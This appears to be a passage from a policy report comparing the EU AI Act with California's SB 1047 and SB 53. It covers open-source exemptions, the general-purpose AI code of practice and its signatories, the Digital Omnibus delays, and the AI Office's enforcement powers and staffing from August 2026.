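Open-source groups had more formal success in Europe than in California, where SB 1047's final text offered them one seat on a nine-member board. One reason is that their interests matched industrial policy. Castro reports that lawmakers worried about the Act's effect on open-source AI because many of Europe's more successful AI startups had released open models. The groups also had help from inside the EU. A staff member of the Open Source Initiative claims, in the forum discussion *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*,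 to have been responsible for creating the Act's open-source exemption while working for the EU.

But a high threshold can spare developers more obligations than an explicit exemption does. A developer who trains an open model with 10^24 operations has no obligations under California's SB 53. In the EU, the same developer must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, because the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 53's threshold.

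### Who signed the code of practice?

The Act states its duties in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

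Open-source advocates won a change during the drafting. An early version called for every developer to have an acceptable use policy, a list of things users may not do. As the Open Source Initiative staff member argued, such a policy is close to unenforceable when people run a model on their own computers. According to Osborne, the third draft let developers answer "none exists."

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Microsoft and Aleph Alpha also signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach, which fits Musk's record of supporting rules meant to prevent catastrophe and opposing others. Google and OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but the Act was already law by the time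 of the code, and refusing to sign would not have exempted them from it.

### The campaign to stop the clock

On July 3, 2025, a week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main remaining duties for two years. The companies included Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, which signed the code later that month. The Commission said there would be no pause.

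Four months later, the European Commission proposed one for part of the Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated November 19, which became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, 2026, according to the European Parliament (2026). It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

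| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
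| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The companies got a delay of 16 months for high-risk uses and a year for products, but none for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Gao (2026) supports this in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reporting that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for their regulators. The lobbying may have made politicians more willing to accept a delay, but they would have had a problem even without the lobbying.

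Besides loosening rules, the omnibus banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and gave the AI Office authority over more systems. Still, it shows a weakness of lawmaking by negotiation. Opponents of a European law can keep asking for changes until each part takes effect, whereas a veto ends a bill at once.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The AI Office can now demand documents, access models to test them, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw models. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, while SB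 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The office may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. It prefers to settle problems through technical discussions with developers before using formal powers.

The break-in at Hugging Face came just before the office got those powers. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Developers of the most advanced models had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year, but it isn't obvious that the Act's definition covers a break-in that injured nobody. California's law had a similar gap.

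On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) contrasts this with the "very cooperative" supervision of the first year. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described complaints from critics within Europe who wanted faster and better-resourced enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised to keep enforcing the Act and to seek an international agreement on AI security, despite opposition from Washington.
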